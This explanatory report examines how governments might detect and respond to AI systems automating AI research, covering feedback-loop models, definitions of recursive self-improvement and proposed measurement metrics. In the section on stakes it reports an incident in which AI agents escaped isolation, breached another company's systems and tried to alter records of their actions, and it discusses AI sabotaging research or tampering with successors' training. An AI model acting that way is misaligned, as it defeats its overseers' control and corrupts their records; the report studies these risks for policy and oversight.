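# Policy for a safe transition to transformative AI: watching for early signs and steering development

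## What a transformative AI transition is, and why governments would watch for its start

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The transition to it is the period in which AI progress speeds up sharply and such AI arrives. Most explanations of why progress would speed up point to the automation of AI research, in which AI systems take over the research and engineering that companies do to make new AI systems, so that each generation helps build the next. AI systems already do some of that work, so governments need a way to tell whether the transition is starting and some idea of what to do if it is.

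Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, has used "transformative AI" since 2016 to mean AI that sets off a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. It later found that most people who came across this definition pictured a much smaller change. To show the size it had in mind, it charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. These measures changed far more after the industrial revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

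The definition is still vague. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists four versions from different authors and reasonably objects that all are somewhat ambiguous, because nobody has said what "comparable to the industrial revolution" would involve. Historians can make that comparison once a change is over, but that is little help to officials who have to make decisions now.

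The economists Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek have tried to make the idea more concrete. Their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* describes a 2025 conference at which they asked colleagues to assume a scenario from Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. In that scenario, millions of AI systems each match or exceed the brightest people in nearly every intellectual field and work 10 to 100 times faster than a person. In July 2026 the three economists helped organise a joint statement, which Forbes (2026) reported. Its signatories hold that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time.

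### How companies build AI models and measure them

An AI model is essentially a large collection of numbers. Training automatically adjusts those numbers, using enormous amounts of data, until the model does its tasks well. Training takes computing power, or "compute", which is the calculation that specialised chips perform. Companies also use compute to run experiments and finished models.

Better algorithms let the same chips do more, so a count of chips alone understates progress. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying training computing power by the gains from better algorithms. A company that doubles its training computing power and also finds methods that need half as much computation for the same result has raised its effective compute fourfold. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, cites Amodei's estimate that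 a single leading company, with people doing the research, makes its methods about four times as efficient each year. Most of this gain comes from small adjustments to the design of models, their training data and the software around them, and little comes from grand new ideas.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, written by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark in June 2026, gives SWE-bench as an example. In this test, a model receives the source code of a real program and a real bug report, and must write a fix that passes the program's own tests. Within two years, models' scores rose from the low single digits to nearly full marks. A benchmark is "saturated" when scores are so high that it can no longer separate a good model from a better one. A capabilities index partly solves this problem by combining many benchmarks into one score, so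 that models from different years can be compared.

Benchmarks measure what a model can do under test conditions, but not how much faster a company works because it has the model. That speedup is called uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies what a human researcher gets done. With an uplift of two, a researcher does two weeks' work in one. Uplift is easy to exaggerate because things that are simple to count, such as lines of code, rise faster than useful results do. Anthropic includes this warning with its own figures.

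### The feedback loop

The statistician I. J. Good set out the underlying argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". In his view, the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

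Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before the year 2000. The novelist Vernor Vinge quotes that forecast in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), where he also writes that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. Good's missed forecast is a reason to distrust confident dates, but it is weaker evidence about the mechanism, which nobody could test in the twentieth century.

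The present-day version of the argument requires much less than a machine that surpasses people at everything. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. It begins with the everyday work of an AI company. Part of that work is engineering, such as writing code, keeping the machines running and overseeing training. The rest is research, which means choosing experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next.

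Suppose a company trains a model that can do some of these tasks as well as its staff can. The company can run many copies of the model at once, so its effective research workforce grows without hiring anyone. The larger workforce finds improvements sooner, including ones that let the same chips run more copies or help each copy get more done. Either kind of improvement enlarges the effective workforce again. The next model can also do tasks that the last one could not, so every later improvement speeds up a larger share of the work. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, if doubling the number of digital researchers yields enough progress to double their number again, the process sustains itself until it meets some other limit.

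Chan and colleagues estimate that the AI workforce could number 20 million researchers, within a range of 2 million to 200 million, while the leading companies employ thousands. They start with the amount of text that OpenAI's computers can generate, around ten trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or a piece of one). They divide that by the roughly 500,000 tokens that models produced on a benchmark of AI research tasks in runs of up to eight hours, which they count as one researcher's working day. The estimate assumes AI systems with expert skill that cost no more to run than today's. Twenty million researchers would also not make twenty million times the progress of one if they duplicated one another's work and had to wait for the same chips. But the field would probably slow down a great deal with a tenth of its present researchers, which suggests that the size of the workforce does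 matter.

Loops of this kind have long existed in chip design, where better computer chips power better design tools. That loop is slow because manufacturing new chips and building data centres take years. Software improvements avoid this delay, so a company that finds a better training method or a more efficient way to run its models can use the improved system for research almost at once. AI systems could also come to replace human labour across most of the research process, rather than assist engineers as chip design tools do.

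Several things slow this process. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each further step tends to need more effort. Experiments need computing power and training needs data, and adding researchers doesn't by itself increase either. Some tasks may resist automation for a long time, and the whole process then waits for the people who do them. At Anthropic, AI systems already write code faster than people can review it, so review has become the bottleneck. Some steps are also inherently slow, such as a large training run, which can last three months or more.

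Sceptics and believers disagree mainly about how these forces balance. In Hyperdimensional, Ball considers how an automated workforce might change that fourfold yearly gain in efficiency. It might multiply the gain by ten, which Ball thinks unlikely, or double it, or increase it by only a fifth if human researchers were already finding most of what there was to find. Tom Davidson of the research institute Forethought, whose model 80,000 Hours calls the most complete it has seen, estimated in March 2025 that the most likely result was three years of progress in one, and that ten years in one was possible. Davidson, Chan and their co-authors read the evidence as suggesting that the loop could overcome the frictions, though they describe that evidence as preliminary, mixed and in places indirect.

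### Why the start matters to policy

Governments would watch for early signs because legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up, while the loop could run its course in months. Arms control takes even longer. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles, as proof that rivals can verify each other's restraint, but adds that the trust and equipment behind such arrangements took decades to build. A government that starts preparing only when the acceleration is obvious will probably finish too late.

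Governments that waited for effects to show up in the economy would act later still. Agrawal and colleagues summarise work by Benjamin Jones, who argues that even unlimited machine intelligence would change the economy with a lag, because physical experiments, regulatory approval and adoption all take time. They also report that Diane Coyle and John Poquiz found that standard measures of national output miss much of what AI does, such as providing free services and improving quality. So AI progress could speed up sharply while growth and employment figures looked normal. Similarly, Open Philanthropy suggests that the industrial revolution's eventual effect may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, although most of the change in people's lives was still to come.

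The earliest evidence will therefore be inside the companies doing the research. They use new models for this work before anyone outside can use them, a practice called internal deployment, so AI systems could take over much of it with no outward sign. Ball expects no single recognisable event to mark the start, and compares the public to a bystander who watches one car pass at 200 miles an hour and another at 300. Both look extremely fast, and only someone who knows cars would realise that the second was close to a record.

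Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, the trend stalls because AI's research judgement does not improve with more data and computing power, or because chips and electricity run short. In the second, AI does most of the work while people still set the direction, and each person's output multiplies. In the third, AI systems design their own successors without human help, which Anthropic calls full recursive self-improvement (others use the phrase more loosely). Anthropic thinks the first is unlikely, though readers may discount its opinion because it has a commercial stake in rapid progress. Governments still have reason to watch, because the three futures call for very different policies and a government that has measured nothing will not know which one it is in.

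### The stakes, and three tasks for policy

Chan and colleagues describe three kinds of danger. The simplest is that society falls behind. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, ship and administer a vaccine. The second danger is loss of control. As people do less of the research, they lose the opportunity and the skill to notice faults, and a system whose aims differ from its makers' could tamper with the training of its successors. Chan and colleagues cite an incident at OpenAI in 2026. About 1,200 AI agents, which were supposed to work on security tests in isolation, coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of what they had done. The third danger concerns the balance of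 power among people. Courts, rival companies and rival states can restrain an actor only while that actor cannot vastly out-think them, and a state that feared a rival was about to get that far ahead might strike first.

None of this is certain, and the same sources give reasons for doubt. AI could become superhuman in mathematics or computer security long before it is superhuman in general, which would leave more time to respond. AI could also speed up safety research. Capabilities might spread quickly enough that no one holds a decisive lead.

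A policy that slows AI down could also do harm, by postponing medical cures and new manufacturing methods that an intelligence explosion could bring years or decades sooner. Good went further and opened the 1965 paper with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Some benefits would have to wait even without such a policy because, as Anthropic concedes, more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use. A few months' delay in AI would therefore do less harm in fields where clinical trials set the pace than in fields where all the work is done on computers.

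The last part of the paper covers what governments should do. Chan and colleagues, an unusual mix of academic researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, propose three tasks. Visibility means finding out how far companies have automated their research, through standard reports to governments and independent auditors. Steering covers the power to set conditions on further development or limit its pace, support for safety research and useful applications, and agreements that lower the risk of conflict between states. Adaptation means preparing society for the results, with emergency plans, quicker institutions, defences against misuse and legal limits on how governments themselves use AI. Chan and colleagues also warn that a badly drafted power to slow research could let a government hold back every company except a favourite. They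 want the preparations made in advance and activated as evidence comes in, which requires some agreement on how to tell that the transition is under way.

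## What it means for the transition to be under way

People who say that the AI transition has begun may mean that AI systems do much of the research, that AI progress is fast, that progress is accelerating, or that the acceleration sustains itself. Each of the first three can be true while the next is false. A company that automates most of its coding may only need closer watching, whereas self-sustaining acceleration could leave little time to respond.

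### Four claims that are easy to confuse

AI systems can do a large share of the research without speeding it up much. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026. Suppose coding used to fill half of a researcher's week and AI now does all of it instantly. The other half takes as long as before, so research goes at most twice as fast. If discoveries have meanwhile become twice as hard to make, progress hasn't sped up at all.

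*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also separates what AI could do from what companies use it for. In the paper's terms, research is automatable once AI can make technical improvements on its own that are at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. Companies might still employ people at that point because adoption is slow or regulation limits it.

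Progress can also be fast without speeding up. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. On an ordinary chart, anything that triples every year curves upward more and more steeply, but its growth rate stays the same. Progress speeds up, in the sense that matters here, only if that rate rises, say from threefold one year to fivefold the next.

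Whether progress is speeding up can depend on the scale used to measure it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives chess programs as an example. Their Elo ratings have climbed in roughly a straight line, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially, because an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength.

Progress can also speed up for reasons that have little to do with AI's help. A company that suddenly hires many more people and buys many more chips will probably improve its models faster, until the money runs out. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining only if AI systems can sustain it without growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute. The company would meet this condition if its growth rate still rose as its AI got better, even with its staff and chips held fixed.

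An acceleration might pass that test for a while and then fail it. Suppose AI is good at making programs run efficiently on existing chips but poor at designing new kinds of model. If those programs already reach 50% of the maximum efficiency, AI can at most double their efficiency, and further progress would require better designs. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. They think AI will very likely help with some parts of model training more than others.

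The term "intelligence explosion" causes further confusion. Cunningham and colleagues define it mathematically, as capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, while Chan and colleagues mean only that years of progress fit into months or less. Some scenarios fall between those definitions. Ord imagines a measure of AI ability that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential, but the measure would still be finite at every date. Ord also points out that AI could make research ten times as fast and then stop speeding it up. The world would still get a decade of progress every year, which would itself be dangerous.

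### Three meanings of recursive self-improvement

People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean acceleration that sustains itself, but also for much weaker claims. The economists Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham compared its meanings in a July 2026 note for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They found agreement only that it refers to feedback from models' abilities to the improvement of models. Some people, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply it to any such feedback. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic reserves it for fully autonomous AI development, and adds that "we are not there yet".

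Cunningham and colleagues point out that if any feedback is enough, the phrase covers almost every technology since the dawn of humanity. By that definition, the transition began long ago. Full autonomy is also a poor marker, because a company could speed up enormously while a few people still chose the direction of its research. A fully autonomous system could also slow down, if discoveries became harder faster than the system became better at making them. Good overlooked this possibility in 1965 when he wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Faster-than-exponential growth comes closer to what a government needs to know about, although whether growth fits that description depends on the scale used to measure it, as the chess example shows.

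*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects the terms used in this debate since 1965 and finds that most never caught on beyond the work that coined them. Even a single author can use "recursive self-improvement" in two ways. In June 2026, when Jack Clark and Marina Favaro published Anthropic's definition, Clark's own newsletter distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which AI designs its successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies starts to compound. Whitfill and Cunningham avoid the phrase as a technical term and instead ask how strong the feedback is and whether it is enough to sustain an acceleration.

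### When the loop sustains itself

Chan and colleagues answer this for a future in which AI does all the research. They start from an equation that economists use to describe innovation. Let A stand for the quality of AI software and E for the effective research workforce. The speed at which software improves is then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much a larger workforce helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. If it is below 1, progress less than doubles, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate that a given workforce can achieve.

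Once AI does all the research, software that needs half the computation doubles the workforce that the same chips can run. Chan and colleagues therefore assume that E is proportional to A, or E = kA for some constant k. Putting this into the equation and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as software improves. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. Chan and colleagues define the returns to research effort as r = λ/β, so progress accelerates when r is greater than 1. In other words, each doubling of software quality has to add more research than it takes to overcome the extra difficulty of the next doubling. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 in the same cases.)

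To see how fast this could go, Chan and colleagues use Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for three subfields of AI research. The estimates average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on recent estimates of how fast software improvements alone raise training efficiency.

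| Doubling of software quality | Months it takes | Months since the start | Pace at the end, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 times |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 2.3 times |
| 6th | 1.1 | 15.1 | 5.1 times |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.2 | 11 times |

After about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. If the pattern continued forever, software would double infinitely many times and become infinitely good by about 19 months, less than two months later. Chan and colleagues accept that this is impossible and that the model breaks down at some earlier point. The timing is sensitive to the inputs. For example, halving the gap between λ and β extends the 17 months to about 32.

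### Diminishing returns

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that if AI automates AI research, each improvement in AI could speed up further research enough to overcome diminishing returns. The usual objection is that discoveries get harder, as in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more research effort. But the products of those industries don't do the research themselves, so a better crop does not add plant breeders.

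The estimates of r only weakly support that reply. Their central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three 90% credible intervals include values below 1, at which progress would fade. The intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. If the model is right, each should contain the true value with 90% probability.

The average λ of 1.40 is also odd. It implies that twice as many researchers would make about 2.6 times as much progress, whereas economists normally assume that they would make less than twice as much. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and there would be no acceleration. This shows that the 17-month figure has very little support, but it doesn't refute the estimate, because λ and β probably depend on each other and a lower λ might come with a lower β.

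Chan and colleagues give several reasons why the true r could differ from these estimates. One reason it could be lower is that the historical data come from years when computing power was also growing quickly. Some improvements, such as the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, help large models much more than small ones. Part of the apparent return to research may therefore come from greater computing power.

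It could also be higher. Most estimates leave out gains made after the main training run, through further training and better software around the model. They also treat a more capable model as equivalent to more researchers, although one genius may solve problems that no number of mediocre researchers could.

Other errors could make the estimates too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published in a subfield, which is misleading if work in neighbouring fields grew at a different rate. Existing estimates also track the cost of training a model, while the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on the cost of running one.

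The discussion so far concerns a future with full automation, but Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop already sustains itself today, when people still do much of the work. They measure AI by its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In past data, each extra point has required about 15% more effective compute, so gaining a point through better algorithms alone would mean making them about 15% more efficient. They also estimate that research effort has been growing about as fast as algorithmic efficiency, so 15% more efficiency takes about 15% more effort. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive, because that increase is enough to produce the next point.

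The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that one of its 2026 models gave about a fourfold uplift. If AI gave no uplift in early 2025, the uplift grew by about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, but also that the gain per point is rising.

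Research effort may now be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that companies find AI much more useful in research than they did before. Unless efficiency is growing faster too, each unit of effort yields less and the loop needs more than 15% per point.

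In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) draws on the same model but finds a much larger gap. He estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam argues that progress gets progressively harder, that even maintaining the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to do that. If so, AI could contribute more and more to research without progress speeding up. Naam still expects very rapid progress by the standards of nearly any other technology, and concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

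A gap that large would be good reason to doubt that a self-sustaining acceleration has begun, but weaker reason to think it is far off. If the strength of the loop doubled every year, it would grow tenfold in a little over three years. Nobody has measured how fast it is growing, and Whitfill and Cunningham write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Computing power, data and hard-to-automate tasks

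Computing power is a constraint because AI researchers test ideas by running experiments. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experiments took about 90% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs took 10%.

How much this matters depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found that if experiments have to grow in proportion to the models, software improvements alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. More efficient algorithms would not remove this limit, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs equally. A company that used the freed compute to train a more powerful model would then need larger experiments to improve it.

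Chan and colleagues reply that researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and that more research might improve those predictions. But small experiments may be a poor guide to what works at the largest scale, and some of the best algorithms of recent years help only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies help settle the question by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power and comparing the results. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

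In practice the supply of chips will not be fixed. More capable AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, which make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues call this an economic feedback loop and note that it is plainly already at work for individual companies. It is slower than the software loop, and shortages of electricity or capital could limit it.

Data could run short too. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Companies have partly got around this in mathematics and coding by letting models make many attempts and training them on whether the attempts succeed. This method suits AI research quite well, because a computer can test whether a change makes a model cheaper to train. It is less suited to biology, where checking an answer may require a slow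 and expensive laboratory experiment.

The critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, sees this as a reason to doubt the whole loop. Recent gains have come largely in work that a computer can mark right or wrong, and Salvaggio argues that this doesn't show that models are improving in the other ways self-improvement requires. Cunningham and colleagues take seriously a similar possibility, that AI could become much better at the narrow skills that improve algorithms while the broad skills that matter to the economy improve at their old pace. AI companies would then see an acceleration that most people did not. This gap might not last, because a system with narrow skills could discover, for instance, how to make models learn from far fewer examples.

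Tasks that need judgement may be the last to be automated. Salvaggio describes an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents received research questions from unpublished papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had to design and run their own experiments without seeing the papers, and human researchers graded the results. The agents managed the engineering, but they made poor use of feedback and carried on with approaches that had obviously failed. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 could not complete some research debugging tasks that experienced people finish in hours or days.

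These failures show which work people still have to do, and that work limits how much AI can speed up research. If people must do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research can go at most ten times as fast as it did without AI. If they must do a hundredth, the limit is a hundred times. A few difficult tasks may therefore slow research greatly without preventing a large acceleration. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Davidson and others, which found that an explosion is possible in principle if automation advances quickly enough in both software and hardware. They add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much those tasks would slow research.

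### Long training runs

In the worked example above, the third doubling takes only 2.6 months, while a large training run can last three months or more. To double that quickly, companies would have to get more than one doubling from a single training run or keep improving a model without retraining it from scratch. Both may be possible, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far such workarounds can go.

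Ord builds a theory of intelligence explosions around this delay. The feedback loop's generation time is how long it takes to complete one cycle. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a limited number of improvements can build on one another in a given period. Growth can still be faster than exponential, but it cannot reach infinity by a particular date, however large each improvement is.

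Growth can become infinite only if the generation time shrinks quickly towards zero. Ord illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose digital researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes half a year. If this continues, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The model works only if nothing else takes time, including building each new computer.

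Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, improving the main training of a model takes months, and changing the software around a model can take seconds. But the quickest loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better, so they would probably run out of improvements soon.

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could plausibly go through several phases if each research cycle improved AI by a fixed proportion. Progress would start at the pace of human researchers. The growth rate would rise as AI took over the research and shortened the cycle, then hold steady at a much higher level. Eventually it would fall as AI approached some limit.

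### A reproduction number for AI research

Mikhail Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines several of these constraints in one number, which works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other. In Burtsev's model, an improvement in AI research ability grows from one development cycle to the next if the number

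R = χ × a / σ

is greater than 1. Here a is how much the improvement could raise research productivity, χ (chi) is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, review and training to reach the next model, and σ (sigma) is how much harder further progress has become. Suppose an improvement could raise research productivity by 10%, half of the gain survives, and further progress becomes 4% harder. Then R is 0.5 × 10 / 4, or 1.25, and the effect grows with each cycle. If further progress became 8% harder, R would be about 0.6 and the effect would die away.

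In the basic model, a company that spends more on researchers and chips makes faster progress without changing R. Rapid progress therefore doesn't prove that the loop amplifies itself. R can also rise above 1 well before anyone notices, because the effect starts small and can grow only by a factor of R in each cycle. Later, R can fall back below 1 as discoveries become harder, until a breakthrough opens up new ones.

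Burtsev also shows that looking at companies one by one could miss the start. Suppose each of two companies has an R of 0.7 from its own work, so neither sustains an acceleration alone. If each also gains 0.4 from the other's published ideas, software and departing staff, the pair has an R of 1.1.

A feedback loop can speed up progress considerably even if it never sustains itself. In one of Burtsev's simulations, R stays below 1, yet feedback brings the most advanced milestone forward from 96 years to 74. Burtsev chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanism, so the dates are not forecasts, but they show why a government should not ignore the loop just because R is below 1.

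### When to say that the transition has begun

Chan and colleagues want governments to detect the onset of an intelligence explosion, but say in a note that defining one precisely is "tricky" and leave the task to future work. Other writers have proposed markers that governments could use. Ajeya Cotra, whose definitions Cunningham's survey quotes, describes three stages in the automation of any field. At adequacy, machines can just barely keep the work going without people. At parity, removing the AI would slow progress more than removing all the people. At supremacy, progress would be faster without the people. Economists have suggested markers in the wider economy, such as world output growing by more than 30% a year.

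| Marker | The transition has begun when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | AI matters more to research than people do | Progress may not speed up |
| Strength of the loop | AI can keep progress accelerating with no growth in outside inputs | Nobody can measure it well, and it may not last |
| Pace | AI makes progress much faster than its earlier trend | It may be a short spurt, and the cause is hard to prove |
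| Economic growth | World output grows several times faster than normal | It comes long after the change in AI research |

In theory, the strength of the loop is the best marker because it concerns the mechanism itself. But Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out that an explosion is under way without strong assumptions about how the returns to research will change. The loop may strengthen or run into a limit after the measurements are taken. Measurements of AI ability are also rough, and a small difference near the threshold can lead to completely different futures.

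The pace of AI progress is probably the most useful marker for policy, provided there is good evidence that AI's own work is causing the acceleration. The dangers that Chan and colleagues describe come largely from having less time to respond, and that time shrinks whether or not the acceleration would sustain itself. Salvaggio reports one claim about pace, METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose in one year by as much as they used to in two. A government that used this marker would sometimes react to a burst of progress that soon ended. That mistake is tolerable if the early responses impose little burden and are easy to reverse, such as asking companies for more data, but it would do much more harm if the marker triggered a halt to research.

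## The signs that can be measured

A government that wants to know whether AI's own work is speeding up AI progress has to measure how fast AI is progressing and then work out the cause. No single number shows both, but there are many partial signs, from the length of task a model can finish to the growth of the whole economy. Some are leading signs, which change before progress speeds up, and others are lagging signs, which change afterwards, when there is less time to act.

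| What the sign tracks | Examples | When it moves | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs to research | Spending, chips, staff | Often early, but for many reasons | Companies; outsiders can estimate totals |
| AI's share of the work | Ratings of tasks, researchers' time, code | Early or as progress speeds up | Companies |
| Ability and pace | Time horizons, capabilities index, tests of judgement | Tests of research skill lead; the overall pace moves with the transition | Anyone for public models, companies for unreleased ones |
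| Human oversight | Permissions, defects, sabotage attempts | Permissions early, defects late | Companies |
| Effects outside | Discoveries, revenue, economic growth | Mostly late | Largely public |

Most of the publicly available signs are late ones. Even METR, which had unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

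The most systematic list of signs comes from GovAI, a research organisation that studies how to govern AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes 14 metrics, grouped by how a company would collect them.

| Source of the data | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments on AI systems | Scores on AI research tasks; comparisons of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams; the share of staged sabotage that oversight catches; tests for behaviour that developers did not intend; yearly falls in the compute needed for a given score |
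| Surveys of staff | Productivity gains that staff report; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Monitoring of daily work | Researchers' use of time; defects in AI-produced work; incidents in which AI systems try to subvert research |
| Company records | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance; uses of compute; capital share of research spending; lists of what AI may do without approval |

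Chan, Padarath and colleagues also rate how hard each metric is to collect and how much a company would mind sharing it. Benchmark scores are easy to collect and to share, which is why companies already publish them. Data on how a company divides its computing power is fairly easy to collect but highly sensitive, because rivals could see from it how productive the company's research is. The researchers concede that many of their metrics lag, so by the time one looks worrying, the chance to intervene may have shrunk considerably.

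### Money, chips and people

The capital share of research spending is the simplest of the 14 to calculate:

capital share = compute costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

Suppose a company spends $6 billion a year on research compute, $3 billion on researchers and $1 billion on other things. Its capital share, the part of total spending that goes to compute, is 60%. If AI takes over enough work that the company moves $2 billion from salaries to compute, the share rises to 80%. Accountants already have these figures, and tax rules on research spending would help make them comparable across companies.

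However, the capital share can rise without any automation. If the same company keeps all its researchers and doubles its compute budget to train a larger model, the share rises to 75%. A change in chip prices would also affect it.

A breakdown of the company's compute use helps to tell these cases apart. A larger training run adds to training compute, while AI systems doing research add to internal inference, which means running finished models for the company's own work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest comparing internal inference with the compute that serves customers, since both would rise if the company were merely growing. The hundredfold increase that OpenAI reported in the share of its research compute devoted to coding models is a sign of this kind. However, internal inference may fall even though AI does just as much research as before, if the company finds a way to run its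 models with half the compute.

Anthropic now tracks how it divides its compute, and the same records could show how much goes to safety research. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. That seems right, because invoices record purchases of chips and electricity, and the chips occupy physical buildings, whereas a claim that AI did a quarter of the research ultimately rests on someone's judgement.

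The number of researchers a company employs is an unreliable sign of how close it is to automating its research. People can become more valuable just before full automation, because each of them directs more machine labour and does the tasks that limit overall progress. A company might therefore keep hiring until quite late, so growth in research staff does not show that full automation is far off, though a sharp fall would be alarming.

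### How much of the research AI does

Researchers' use of time is a more direct measure. Under the GovAI proposal, software would classify what is on a researcher's screen, and the company would report the mean and median share of time spent on activities such as writing code, designing experiments, analysing results, instructing AI systems and checking their output. A shift in time from the first three activities to the last two would be strong evidence of automation, and researchers would not have to estimate how much more productive they felt.

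Time records miss the work a researcher does when solving a problem on a walk, and they cannot show whether an hour of reviewing AI's code is more tiring than an hour of writing code. A change in the company's priorities could also shift the figures. AI makes it easier to sort recorded screen activity automatically, but staff may reasonably object to having their screens watched.

Another approach is to list all the tasks that AI researchers do and ask how much of each one AI can take on. Economists do this for the wider economy with O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations, but its entry for computer scientists contains tasks as vague as analysing problems that involve hardware and software. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, replaces that entry with more than sixty specific tasks in six categories and rates each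 task from 0 to 5. One group of tasks, for example, covers watching a training run, catching problems as they emerge and getting the run back on course.

| Rating | AI's part in the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Marginal: occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing |
| 2 | Assists: speeds up parts, while a person drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates: does large chunks under close direction |
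| 4 | Leads: completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous: does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

In September 2026 Anthropic applied this scale to its own research, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks, sorted them into a tree from broad kinds of work to narrower ones, and had its own model, Claude, rate how far AI had automated them. AI led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. None of the measured work was fully autonomous.

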